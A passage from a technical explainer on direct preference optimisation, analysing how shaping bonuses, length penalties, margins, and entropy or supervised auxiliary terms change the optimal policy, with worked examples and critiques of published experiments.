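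In the experiments, α did affect the results. Kwon and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.5 and found that 0.7 worked best. They also used the sum of the shaping terms to predict which response in a pair annotators preferred. Under valid shaping, the two sums would be equal and could not distinguish the responses. They reported 25.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.6 per cent for summed log-probabilities. Random guessing would be right half the time, so neither figure is good evidence that these sums track human preferences.

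The final value also depends on the absolute level of the teacher's logits, which DPO does not determine because it trains only the token probabilities. Adding the same number to all of the teacher's logits after a given text raises V by that number but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two teachers with identical token probabilities can therefore give a student different bonuses.

### What the teacher's bonus achieved

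In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the teacher for a 1-billion-parameter one, using an existing set of about 7,000 preference pairs. The experimenters had already fine-tuned both models on the same 10,000 example answers. Neither model has to generate new responses, because the teacher only needs one pass over the responses already in the data set.

On MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers to open-ended questions, the TVKD student scored 3.97, the plain DPO student 3.70 and the teacher 5.74. With a second data set, HelpSteer2, the TVKD student scored 3.98 and the DPO student 3.77. The gains were smaller for three other pairs of teacher and student, between 0.01 and 0.11 points. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, TVKD averaged 41.6 and DPO 35.5, but most of this difference came from TruthfulQA, on which the DPO student scored only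 0.6.

Kwon and colleagues also replaced V with other signals from the teacher. They call a signal action-dependent if it concerns the token in the response, and state-dependent if it summarises the teacher's predictions at that point in the text. The last column gives the win rate against TVKD on AlpacaEval.

| Teacher signal | Type | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the chosen token | Action | 3.61 | 37.2% |
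| Log-probability of the chosen token | Action | 3.43 | 32.5% |
| Probability of the likeliest token | State | 3.79 | 36.1% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | State | 3.90 | 48.8% |
| Average logit | State | 3.45 | 49.4% |
| V, as in TVKD | State | 3.97 | 50.0% |

They attribute the weaker results for action-dependent signals to breaking policy invariance. But all six signals can change the target, because each can have different totals for different responses. For example, the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response. Each token's log-probability is also a potential difference, where the potential is the log-probability of the text so far. These differences telescope exactly as those of V do, and they change the target for the same reason.

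If the state-dependent signals preserved the DPO target, they would all give the same training run as plain DPO. Their MT-Bench scores range from 3.45 to 3.97, while plain DPO scores 3.70. The table is better evidence about which bonuses are useful than about whether they preserve the DPO target.

The gains are consistent with a changed target. A larger model may give higher final values to answers that the judges also like, and a student that moves towards those answers will score better. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate teacher could lead the student to a worse policy. If the final value were 0 for every response, all of the teacher's values would cancel in this loss, so an inaccurate teacher could do no harm through it.

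### Length terms

The same algebra explains an earlier method that openly changes the target. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied why DPO makes models verbose. The preferred answers were on average only 5 per cent longer than the rejected ones in a data set of dialogues from Anthropic, and 8 per cent longer in a set of summaries. Models trained on these data with plain DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

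Their remedy, R-DPO, starts from an RLHF objective with a penalty of α for each token. If |y| is the number of tokens, the optimum is proportional to π_ref exp((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model adds α|y| to each implicit reward inside the DPO loss:

−E log σ(Δ + α|y_w| − α|y_l|).

This loss gives the longer response the larger bonus, but the trained policy writes shorter responses. Park and colleagues describe the term as a learning rate for each example, which is higher when the shorter response wins than when the longer one does. Because the adjustment depends on which response wins, it shifts the point at which wins and losses balance, and so changes the optimum. An adjustment that was the same whichever response won would leave the optimum unchanged.

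As with a bonus on the reward, the strength of the correction depends heavily on β. Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 for one set of dialogue models, with three values of β. By the closed form, 50 extra tokens divide an answer's weight by 2.7 at β = 0.5, by 148 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.05.

In experiments, R-DPO made answers much shorter. At the same β, the length term did not significantly change the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one in the data set. Among models that wrote answers of similar length, those with the length term and a weaker KL penalty had win rates nearly 20 per cent higher on dialogue, and nearly 15 per cent higher on summaries, than plain DPO models with β = 0.5. The length term let the policy move further from the reference without becoming verbose.

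The length term did not remove the implicit reward's preference for length on every kind of answer. The implicit reward had little or no relationship with length on answers from the data set, but length explained between 30 and 46 per cent of its variation on answers that the trained models wrote themselves, including in models trained with the length term. Annotators had never compared the models' own answers, so the loss constrained the implicit rewards of those answers only through generalisation from other examples.

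Later tests of R-DPO gave very different results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that it reduced the average response length from 1,709 to 1,613, and calls this 6 per cent reduction too limited to resolve length bias. When Ferrara and colleagues tested a model with half a billion parameters, the average answer had 289 tokens before preference training, 385 after plain DPO and 311 after R-DPO with α = 0.005. When they raised α to 0.02, the average fell to 138 tokens, and the share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent under plain DPO.

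### Corrections to the loss and corrections to the reward

The rise in Markdown is an example of what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. A developer makes the reward depend less on one unwanted trait, and optimisation then increases another trait associated with the first. The length penalty in their GRPO experiment similarly made the model express more confidence, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent.

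The closed form shows how this can happen even if training works perfectly. Suppose response A in the example is long and is the only response that admits uncertainty. If a developer adds a bonus of 1 to A inside the DPO loss to discourage length, A's probability falls from 17.9 to 7.4 per cent, and so does the share of answers that admit uncertainty. If the reference policy also produced short answers that admit uncertainty, some of the probability taken from A would go to them, and the side effect would be smaller.

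Lamparth and colleagues divide corrections for DPO into two types. An operator-side correction subtracts cφ(x,y), where φ measures the unwanted trait, directly from the implicit reward of a trained policy π. The new optimal policy is proportional to π exp(−cφ/β). A loss-side correction changes the DPO objective or the preference data, and the developer then retrains the policy.

R-DPO corrects for length in the training loss. In the ideal case, it has the same optimum as subtracting α|y| from plain DPO's implicit reward, or as applying a length penalty of the same size in RLHF. But an actual R-DPO run may not reach this optimum and may change the implicit reward in other ways, so a developer cannot assume that its implicit reward differs from plain DPO's only by α|y|.

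Other length corrections do not fit the closed form above, which applies to a fixed bonus that the developer adds. SimPO, for example, has no reference policy and divides the log-probability of a response by its length, so it rescales the implicit reward by a different factor for each response.

For both types of correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend sampling answers from the policy before and after the change, then measuring their quality and any other traits that might have shifted. They prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot always replace this comparison, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. Their proof keeps the rewards, the correction and the response set the same and varies only the reference policy, giving four cases with identical scores on that set. The correction succeeds in the first case, improves quality but changes an unwanted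 trait in the second, replaces one bias with another without improving quality in the third, and lowers quality in the fourth.

They also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. For five of them, including R-DPO, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others showed an improvement on answers from the trained policy, but their papers did not report enough about other traits to rule out substitution.

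### When changing the target is the aim

A bonus inside the loss can also correct for a known bias in the labels. Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, but all annotators overrate A by 1. Their choices then follow rewards of 1, 1 and 2, and plain DPO gives A a probability of 0.372. If the developer adds a bonus of 1 for A inside the loss, the bonus accounts for the bias and the policy only has to fit the true qualities. A's probability falls to 0.179, the same as with unbiased labels. The bonus recovers the policy the developer wanted because it changes the target that the labels imply.

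Ferrara and colleagues developed bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) for this purpose. The developer names a trait, such as length or formatting. Inside the loss, the method adds a parameter θ to the implicit reward of each response that has the trait. Training estimates θ along with the policy. One version uses the same θ for all annotators, and another estimates a separate θ for each annotator.

We cannot tell from the labels alone how much of a shared preference is bias. If θ increases by c and the reward for the trait decreases by c, every predicted choice stays the same. In the example, a θ of −1, 0 or 1 for A gives a probability of 0.372, 0.179 or 0.074, and all three policies fit the labels equally well. In general, moving c from θ into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of producing a response with the trait, rather than an otherwise identical one without it, by exp(c/β). When annotators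 differ, the data can show that one favours the trait more than another, but not whether their average preference is justified.

The developer therefore needs to decide how common the trait should be. One option is to keep it about as common as in the reference policy, which Ferrara and colleagues aim for by starting training from that policy with θ = 0. Another is to choose a target rate and search for the offset that produces it. Ferrara and colleagues describe this choice as a normative decision that the labels cannot determine.

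They tested the method on answers that ended with a signature, using simulated annotators who favoured names associated with women by about 1 on the reward scale. At β = 0.1, a preference of that size would multiply the policy's odds of using such a name by about 22,000. The half-billion-parameter reference model used these names about 50 per cent of the time. Plain DPO raised the figure to 96 per cent, while BA-DPO with one shared θ raised it only to 55 per cent. After the signatures were removed, a separate reward model scored the two methods' answers nearly the same for quality.

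With real annotators and length as the trait, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that plain DPO had added, while R-DPO removed between 77 and 89 per cent. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO overcorrected. They measured how accurately each policy's implicit reward predicted held-out labels, and subtracted the accuracy on pairs of similar length from the accuracy on pairs that differed in length. For the smaller model, the difference was 0.13 for plain DPO, 0.02 for BA-DPO with one shared θ, and −0.04 for R-DPO, which they interpret as a new bias towards short answers.

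That interpretation is uncertain, because a reward with no length bias can also give a negative value. Suppose one answer in every pair is better by 1, the longer answer is better half the time, and annotators overrate the longer answer by 1. An unbiased reward then predicts 73 per cent of choices between answers of similar length. When the lengths differ, it predicts 88 per cent of choices if the better answer is longer and 50 per cent if it is shorter, for an average of 69 per cent. Subtracting the 73 per cent for similar lengths from this average gives −0.04, the same as the figure for R-DPO.

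## Margins for the preferred response and losses that fall by construction

Unlike a response-level bonus, a label-dependent margin goes to whichever response the annotator preferred, so it changes sides when the label does. The loss is

−E log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is again the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Many papers write the margin as γ, but m avoids confusion with the discount factor. With a positive m, the preferred response must lead by m before the pair's loss drops to log 2. A negative m rewards the policy for every label, whatever the policy does.

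### Offsets and target margins

Plain DPO ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, therefore subtract an offset that grows with the difference between the two responses' scores:

m = α f(score of y_w − score of y_l).

The scores can come from a classifier or from human ratings, f is an increasing function, and α = 0 gives plain DPO.

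If f leaves the score difference unchanged, the offset changes sign when the label does. The offset is then equivalent to a bonus for each response, and the policy moves towards high-scoring responses. Amini and colleagues mostly use the logarithm instead. This requires the preferred response to have the higher score, and it makes the offset negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. In their film-review experiment, a sentiment classifier gives scores between 0 and 2. Two positive reviews with scores of 1.9 and 1.8 have an offset of −2.3, while a positive and a negative review with scores of 1.9 and 0.1 have an offset of 0.59. The method therefore works more by relaxing the required margin for near-ties than by raising it for clear-cut pairs.

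*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses one constant margin, m, for all pairs, usually between 0.5 and 1.5. SimPO's implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token. It omits the reference policy, so SimPO's optimum would differ from π* even with no margin. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes m as a substitute for the reference policy, because SimPO subtracts m where DPO subtracts β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) from the model's own log-ratio. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the sign of DPO's term but leaves m unchanged.

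Later methods vary the margin from pair to pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes ODPO (the offset method) and SimPO as one loss with different implicit rewards, and its own method, γ-PO, adjusts each pair's margin during training. Yang and colleagues derive a margin from a constrained version of RLHF, so they change the objective on purpose. In their simplest variant the margin is a constant, which they estimate by averaging 1/π_ref over the responses in the data. This quantity is enormous for whole responses (about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each), so the rarest responses dominate the average and its coefficient has to be tiny.

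### The gap that minimises the loss

Take a pair in which y₁ wins with true probability p, and let h be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. When y₁ wins, Δ = h. When y₂ wins, Δ = −h. The loss subtracts the margin in both cases, so its average is

−p log σ(h − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−h − m).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p σ(m − h) = (1 − p) σ(m + h).

The left side is the average push towards y₁, and the right side is the average push towards y₂. With m = 0 the solution is h = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the true reward gap d. For any margin, replacing p with σ(d) and solving for h gives

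h = d/2 + arcsinh(e^m sinh(d/2)),

where sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and arcsinh is its inverse.

If annotators prefer y₁ in 70 per cent of comparisons, d is 0.847. A margin of 1 raises the learned gap to 1.431, and a margin of −1 lowers it to 0.583. The gap always has the same sign as d, so the better response keeps the higher implicit reward, and a pair that splits annotators evenly keeps a gap of zero. But the margin changes the model's implied win rate for y₁, which is 81 per cent with a margin of 1 and 64 per cent with a margin of −1. The effect on the policy can be much larger. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by about 4,800 without a margin and by about 1.6 million with a margin of 1.

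A developer can't undo this by choosing another β, because the margin doesn't multiply all gaps by the same factor. When d is small, h is about d(1 + e^m)/2, so a margin of 1 multiplies slight preferences by 1.86. When d is large, h is about d + m. Large margins distort slight preferences most. With m = 6, a 55 per cent preference produces a gap of 4.5 instead of 0.2.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, found a collapse of this kind. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with SimPO on two kinds of data and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On pairs with a small reward gap, the win rate was 49.5 per cent with a margin of 1, 46.9 with 3 and 3.2 with 6. On pairs with a large gap, it stayed between 30 and 31.5 per cent. They conclude that the right margin depends on the gaps in the data, which is consistent with the formula. However, they set β to 2 for the small-gap data and to 10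 for the large-gap data, and in SimPO the required difference in log-probability per token is the margin divided by β. A margin of 6 therefore required a difference of 3 on the small-gap data, which is a factor of 20 in the typical token probability, but only 0.6 on the large-gap data, a factor of 1.8. The difference in β may explain the collapse as well as the difference in data does.

### Gaps that no longer add up

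A policy has one implicit reward for each response, so the gaps between those rewards must add up. In the running example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the gap between C and A must equal the gap between C and B plus the gap between B and A. With a margin of 1, the formula turns true gaps of 1 into 1.648 and a true gap of 2 into 2.878. But two gaps of 1.648 add up to 3.295, so no policy can match all three pairs, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class.

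The best policy is then a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators compared. These are the optimal policies at β = 1:

| Margin | Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any two pairs, or all three | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 1 | A–B and B–C | 0.067 | 0.209 | 0.724 |
| 1 | A–B and A–C | 0.089 | 0.278 | 0.633 |
| 1 | A–C and B–C | 0.098 | 0.202 | 0.700 |
| 1 | All three, equally often | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.697 |

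In plain DPO, the choice of pairs affects how fast the estimate improves but not the policy it approaches. Once a margin is added, two developers with the same annotators and unlimited labels can end up with different optimal policies because they sampled different pairs.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a theorem that separates margins from response-level bonuses. Response-level bonuses can absorb a set of margins if each response can be given a number so that every margin equals the winner's number minus the loser's. A constant nonzero margin m fails this test when A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, because the first two comparisons put A's number 2m above C's, while the third requires a difference of m. It also fails when a single pair is labeled in both directions, because the same difference would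 have to equal both m and −m.

Such conflicts within one prompt are rare in the audited data sets. In the HelpSteer2 training data, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had only one distinct pair of responses. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 did, and only one prompt had a loop of three or more responses. When a prompt has one pair and that pair has a single label, a constant margin m is formally the same as giving the winner m/2 and the loser −m/2. Conflicts then arise only between similar pairs from different prompts, because the model can't fit them independently.

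### Reweighting instead of subtracting

Margin Adaptive DPO, or MADPO, does not subtract a margin. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains a reward model and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

σ(cg)/σ(g),

where g is the reward model's gap in favour of the labelled winner. The factor c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If y₁ wins with probability σ(d), these weights make the average loss the same as if y₁ won with probability σ(cd). The optimal gap is therefore cd, as Rho states in a proposition. Like a positive margin, this preserves the order of each pair and exaggerates slight preferences. The gaps also stop adding up: if c is 2 for a gap of 1 and 1.5 for a gap of 2, the targets are 2 and 3.

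The proposition does not hold for the strong preferences that the method is supposed to shrink. To keep training stable, MADPO sets the weight to 1 when the label contradicts the reward model by more than a threshold τ. When d exceeds τ, the optimal gap becomes log(σ(cd)/σ(−d)). With τ = 2, d = 3 and c = 0.5, the proposition gives a target of 1.5, but the minimiser is 2.85, close to the original gap of 3. The lower weight can still slow training on these pairs, so it may work as regularisation in a short run.

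The safeguard does prevent unstable training. Rho reversed the labels of 30 per cent of the training pairs, choosing pairs with large gaps, and turned off gradient clipping. The size of the gradient rose by orders of magnitude without the safeguard but stayed close to plain DPO's with it.

Rho tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. MADPO's wins over plain DPO exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the gain came from exaggerating slight preferences, the part of the method that clearly moves the target. Against the untrained model, a version that only exaggerated slight preferences had a net win rate of 80 to 83 per cent, compared with 48 to 52 for a version that only shrank strong preferences and 42 to 45 for plain DPO.

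### A win by more than the margin

Amini and colleagues interpret the margin loss as the negative log-probability that y₁ has the higher reward by more than m, after independent Gumbel noise is added to the two implicit rewards. With this noise, the probability that y₁ has the higher reward is σ(h), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability that it is higher by more than m is σ(h − m).

An ordinary label, however, records only which response won, not by how much, so Khorasani and colleagues call their margin losses surrogates rather than likelihoods of the labels. If two responses have equal rewards and m = 1, each wins by more than the margin in 27 per cent of comparisons, and the other 46 per cent fit neither label. If m = −1, the two supposed probabilities are 73 per cent each, which add up to 146 per cent.

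Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a term "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models. In sport, however, the home side is known before the match, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to one. SimPO always assigns the disadvantage to the preferred response, after the preference is known, so the corresponding probabilities do not add up to one.

The margin does belong in the likelihood if annotators can declare a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the Rao-Kupper model, in which a comparison is a tie when neither response wins by more than m. A tie then has probability

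(e^(2m) − 1) σ(h − m) σ(−h − m),

which is exactly the part missing from the two win probabilities. With a term for ties in the loss, the three probabilities add up to one, and the minimiser recovers the true gap if the model is correct.

Dropping the ties but keeping the margin does not recover the true gap. Suppose the true gap and the margin are both 1. Annotators then prefer y₁ in 50 per cent of comparisons and y₂ in 12 per cent, and declare a tie in the rest. Plain DPO on the decided comparisons gives a gap of 1.43, and DPO with the correct margin gives 2.21. Only the loss that includes the ties gives 1.

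### Lower loss, worse fit

When the probabilities assigned to the possible labels add up to one, the average negative log-probability of the labels cannot be lower than their entropy. A negative margin makes the probabilities add up to more than one, so the training loss can fall below the entropy, while a positive margin makes them add up to less than one, so the loss stays above it.

The next table shows both effects for a pair in which one response wins 70 per cent of the time. The last column gives the resulting policy's plain DPO loss, computed without the added term. The last row uses a response-level bonus instead of a margin.

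| Added term | Gap at the minimum | Lowest training loss | Plain DPO loss of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Margin of 1 | 1.431 | 1.105 | 0.644 |
| Margin of −1 | 0.583 | 0.283 | 0.618 |
| Bonus of 1 for the usual winner | −0.153 | 0.611 | 0.727 |

Adding a reward of 1 to the labelled winner, which is a margin of −1, more than halves the lowest training loss, from 0.611 to 0.283, but the resulting policy fits the preferences less well than the plain DPO policy. A margin of 1 nearly doubles the lowest training loss, but the policy's plain loss rises only from 0.611 to 0.644. The training losses in the third column measure different quantities, so comparing them does not show which policy is better.

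A developer could reach any training loss above zero this way without training the model. With m = −10, a model identical to its reference already has a loss of about 0.00005 and almost no gradient. At the start of training, the average push towards the usual winner is (2p − 1)σ(m). For p = 0.7, this is 0.2 without a margin, 0.11 with m = −1, and 0.00002 with m = −10.

A positive margin strengthens the push, to 0.29 with m = 1. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that SimPO's margin keeps the push strong after the preferred response is already ahead. According to the paper, the push lasts until the lead in log-probability per token reaches m/β, and it drives the model's token scores to extremes whether or not the answer is factually correct. With the logistic loss, however, the push does not stop at that lead. It is still at half its maximum there and fades only gradually as the lead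 grows. In the ideal case, the lead stops growing because of the opposite push from annotators who preferred the other response.

Khorasani and colleagues saw a loss fall by construction in an early version of their method, which divides Δ − m by a scale q. A small network learns q for each prompt as a measure of how noisy the preferences are. When the network trained alongside the policy, nearly every q rose to the upper limit of 2, and the average was 1.99. Most pairs had not reached their margin, and for those pairs a larger q lowers the loss without any change in the policy. If Δ − m is −1, for example, doubling q from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.97. The resulting model won 52.6 per cent of comparisons against a version with q fixed at 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 57).

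### A bonus that predicts the labels

A response-level bonus can't push the loss below the floor, because the two responses' win probabilities still add up to one. But it can bring the loss close to the floor before training starts. For example, adding a bonus of 1 to the response that wins 70 per cent of the time lowers the initial loss from 0.693 to 0.613, although the policy is still identical to its reference. The bonus alone implies a win rate of 73 per cent, which is nearly correct, so the policy needs to change very little to minimize the loss.

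Training then moves the policy in the wrong direction. It lowers the loss only from 0.613 to 0.611, by reducing the implied win rate from 73 to 70 per cent. The policy's own gap goes from 0 to −0.153, in favour of the response that annotators usually reject. Computed without the bonus, this policy's loss is 0.727, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.693.

The gradient weakens for the same reason. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the gap is σ(h + b) − p, where b is the bonus. In plain DPO it starts at −0.2, and gradient descent widens the gap. With a bonus of 0.5 it starts at −0.08, so the policy learns more slowly and stops at a gap of 0.347. With a bonus of 0.847 the derivative is zero and the loss is at its minimum from the first step, so the policy never changes even though the training curve looks perfect.

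A larger drop in loss at the start therefore shows only how well the bonus predicts the labels, not whether it helps the policy learn.

### Separating improvement from arithmetic

The simplest check is to remove the term and score the trained policy on the plain DPO loss, as in the last column of the table. The comparison must use the same β and reference policy for every method, including methods like SimPO that train without a reference. It should also use held-out pairs, because a policy can lower its loss on the training pairs by memorising them. With enough held-out pairs, the gap between the plain loss and the floor measures how far the policy's implied win rates are from the true ones.

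Some of these differences are small. In the 70 per cent example, an evaluator would need about 1,000 held-out labels before the difference in loss between a gap of 0.583 and one of 0.847 reached two standard errors. Ranking accuracy cannot replace held-out loss here, because the first three policies in the table all rank the pair correctly.

Held-out DPO loss measures how well a policy fits the labels, which is not always the developer's aim. A term that corrects a bias in the labels should raise this loss. But if the developer claims that the term leaves the optimum unchanged, a higher loss at convergence on ample data is evidence against the claim.

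An exact calculation can test whether an added term changes the optimal policy, without training a language model. It starts with three responses, a reference policy and true rewards, from which one computes the preference probabilities. One then minimises the average loss over all distributions on the three responses and compares the result with π*. The example should include all three pairs, with labels in both directions, because gaps that fail to add up across pairs can go unnoticed when only one pair is used. A mismatch is enough to disprove a general claim of invariance, but proving the claim takes more than one matching example.

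Another useful control is to train with a shuffled copy of the bonus, which assigns the same values to the wrong responses. If the shuffled bonus favours a random response in each pair by 1, the initial loss rises from 0.693 to 0.813. A real bonus that lowers the initial loss must therefore be related to the labels. If the shuffled bonus improves the final answers as much as the real one, the improvement does not come from the information in the bonus. For margins based on the strength of each preference, the developer can shuffle the strengths among pairs, which keeps the average margin the same. Shuffling a constant margin does nothing, so the better control there is plain DPO with a smaller β, chosen to move the policy equally far from the reference.

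### What margins did in experiments

Amini and colleagues made this last kind of comparison. In the film-review experiment, they trained DPO and ODPO with 14 values of β and measured the reward and the divergence from the reference for two sets of samples per model. They picked out the results that no other result beat on both measures. With 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, all of these came from ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs two-thirds did. ODPO's advantage therefore did not come only from moving further from the reference. An offset equal to the plain score difference needed a divergence of about 1 to reach a reward of 0.8, whereas the logarithmic offset needed only 0.4. This fits the logarithmic offset's looser requirement for near-ties, where a wide gap adds divergence but little reward.

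The results for summaries, where the scores came from human ratings, were less clear. ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of direct comparisons against DPO at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, only the 62 per cent result is more than two standard errors from 50 per cent.

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's margin to measure its contribution. For a Mistral model without earlier preference training, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 16.8 per cent. For a version already tuned to follow instructions, it fell only from 32.1 to 30.9. When they increased the margin, accuracy at ranking held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate rose at first and then fell, and the preferred responses became less likely on average. A developer who chose the margin by ranking accuracy would therefore have made it too large.

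Khorasani and colleagues compared several methods on HelpSteer3 with two Llama models. Their fixed-margin DPO subtracts the annotators' strength rating, from 1 to 3, and their version of ODPO subtracts 0.75 times the same rating. A reward model judged each method's answers against those of plain DPO on two separate sets of prompts. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Method | 1B model, 400 prompts | 1B model, 800 prompts | 8B model, 400 prompts | 8B model, 800 prompts |
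|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-margin DPO | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| ODPO | 53.9 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| SimPO | 54.1 | 51.2 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| γ-PO | 47.3 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 49.8 |
| Their full method | 62.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

The γ-PO row serves as an unintended control because, with the update rule and settings that Khorasani and colleagues list, γ-PO changes each pair's gap by less than 0.0001, which makes its loss almost identical to DPO's. Its win rate should therefore be close to 50 per cent, but it ranges from 47 to 55, and the 95 per cent interval for the 54.6 excludes 50. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, and each method was trained only once per model. Judged against the γ-PO results, a strength-based margin alone had no clear effect on the smaller model and at most a modest benefit on the larger one.

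Their full method adds length normalisation and a learned scale for each prompt. To prevent the scale from lowering the loss by construction, they fit it before training the final policy, with its geometric mean over the training prompts held at 1, and then freeze it. As a control, they also trained the 8B model with every scale set to 1. It won 62.0 and 56.6 per cent against plain DPO on the two sets of prompts, and the full method beat it directly in 57.7 per cent of comparisons on the larger set. The learned scale therefore seems to have improved the answers themselves, though the comparison again rests on one run of each method.

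Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether the strength ratings are informative. When the other annotators agreed on the winner, a held-out annotator chose the same response 96.4 per cent of the time if the others had rated the preference as weak, and every time if they had rated it as strong. This supports giving strong preferences more influence, but it does not establish that a rating of 3 represents three times the reward gap of a rating of 1, as the margins in the experiment assume.

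## Supervised, entropy and exploration terms added beside the objective

Some auxiliary terms, such as the policy's entropy or the probability it gives to a set of example answers, are functions of the whole policy rather than bonuses for single responses. Developers multiply these terms by a coefficient and add them to the objective. Such a term preserves the target policy π* only if it is stationary there, meaning that a small change to π* does not change the term to first order. Otherwise, the optimum moves away from π* and returns only as the coefficient goes to zero.

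### The stationarity condition

Let J be the original objective and λG the added term. Suppose the policy class is unrestricted and π* gives every response some probability, so a small amount of probability can move between any two responses in either direction. The proof takes two lines:

- Because π* maximises J, a small move of probability changes J by zero to first order.
- If π* also maximises J + λG, the same move changes the sum by zero, so it changes G by zero.

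For a single prompt, this means that the derivative of G with respect to π(y|x), taken at π*, must be the same for every response. Write g(x,y) for that derivative at the new optimum. Setting the derivative of the KL-regularised objective plus λG to zero gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) + λg(x,y))/β).

A separate term λG therefore acts like a response-level bonus of λg, except that the size of the bonus depends on the policy. The term preserves the optimum when the bonus is the same for every response to a given prompt. Stationarity is also sufficient for optimality if J + λG is concave. If it is not concave, a large λ can make a different policy optimal.

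One useful term is a penalty λ KL(π ‖ π_k) for departing from π_k, the policy from the previous training round. The penalty slows each update, but its derivative is zero once the policy stops changing, so training can still settle only at the original objective's optimal policy, π*. With λ = β, each exact update halves the remaining difference in log-odds between the policy and π*.

For other terms, the size of the change depends on β, as it does for response-level bonuses. To first order, the log-probability of a response changes by λ/β times the difference between the response's g and the average g under π*.

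### Entropy bonuses

Developers add an entropy bonus to keep a policy from settling too early on a few answers. The entropy is −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), which is highest when all responses are equally likely. With weight τ, the objective becomes the average under π of

r + β log π_ref − (β + τ) log π.

This has the same form as the original objective, so the same argument gives the optimum:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+τ)) exp(r(x,y)/(β+τ)).

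The right side is also π* raised to the power β/(β+τ), so the bonus flattens the target policy. It leaves π* unchanged only if π* is already uniform. In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimum moves as follows:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (π*) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.293 | 0.527 |
| 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.298 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.320 | 0.430 |

Even at τ = 1, the new policy scores only 0.024 less than π* on the original objective. The effect can be much larger for text, where a prompt has many unlikely responses. Suppose π* gives one response a probability of 90 per cent and divides the rest equally among 1,000 others. The first response's probability falls to 80 per cent with τ = β/10, and to 9 per cent with τ = β. A developer who wants the bonus only for exploration can reduce τ to zero before training ends, which restores the original target.

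### Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses

The supervised term λE[−log π(y_w|x)] is the usual remedy when DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) traces that problem to DPO's gradient. The loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the preferred one's, by a factor of π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x). As the rejected response becomes rare, training does more to suppress it than to promote the preferred one. In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses first became more likely and then less likely, while responses outside the data gained probability.

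This explanation is incomplete. The two sensitivities are equal and opposite in log-probabilities, so the result also depends on how the network's parameters affect each response. The simulated annotator also never made a mistake, so no opposing labels stopped the gap from widening.

The supervised term pulls the policy towards the distribution of chosen responses. Let p_w(y|x) be the share of comparisons for prompt x in which y is the chosen response. The derivative of the term with respect to π(y|x) is −λp_w(y|x)/π(y|x), which is the same for every response only when π = p_w. The term therefore preserves π* only if π* = p_w. The two generally differ, because only π* depends on β and only p_w depends on which pairs the developer selected.

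| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π* at β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Chosen responses, pairs drawn from π_ref | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.304 |
| Chosen responses, all three pairs equally often | 0.129 | 0.333 | 0.537 |
| Optimum of DPO plus the supervised term, λ = 0.1, pairs drawn from π_ref | 0.219 | 0.327 | 0.454 |

Response A has the lowest reward and loses most of its comparisons with B and C. But when the pairs come from the reference policy, A appears in so many of them that it is still the most common chosen response. With a weight of 0.1, the supervised term moves the optimum well towards the distribution of chosen responses, even with unlimited data.

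### The supervised term as pessimism

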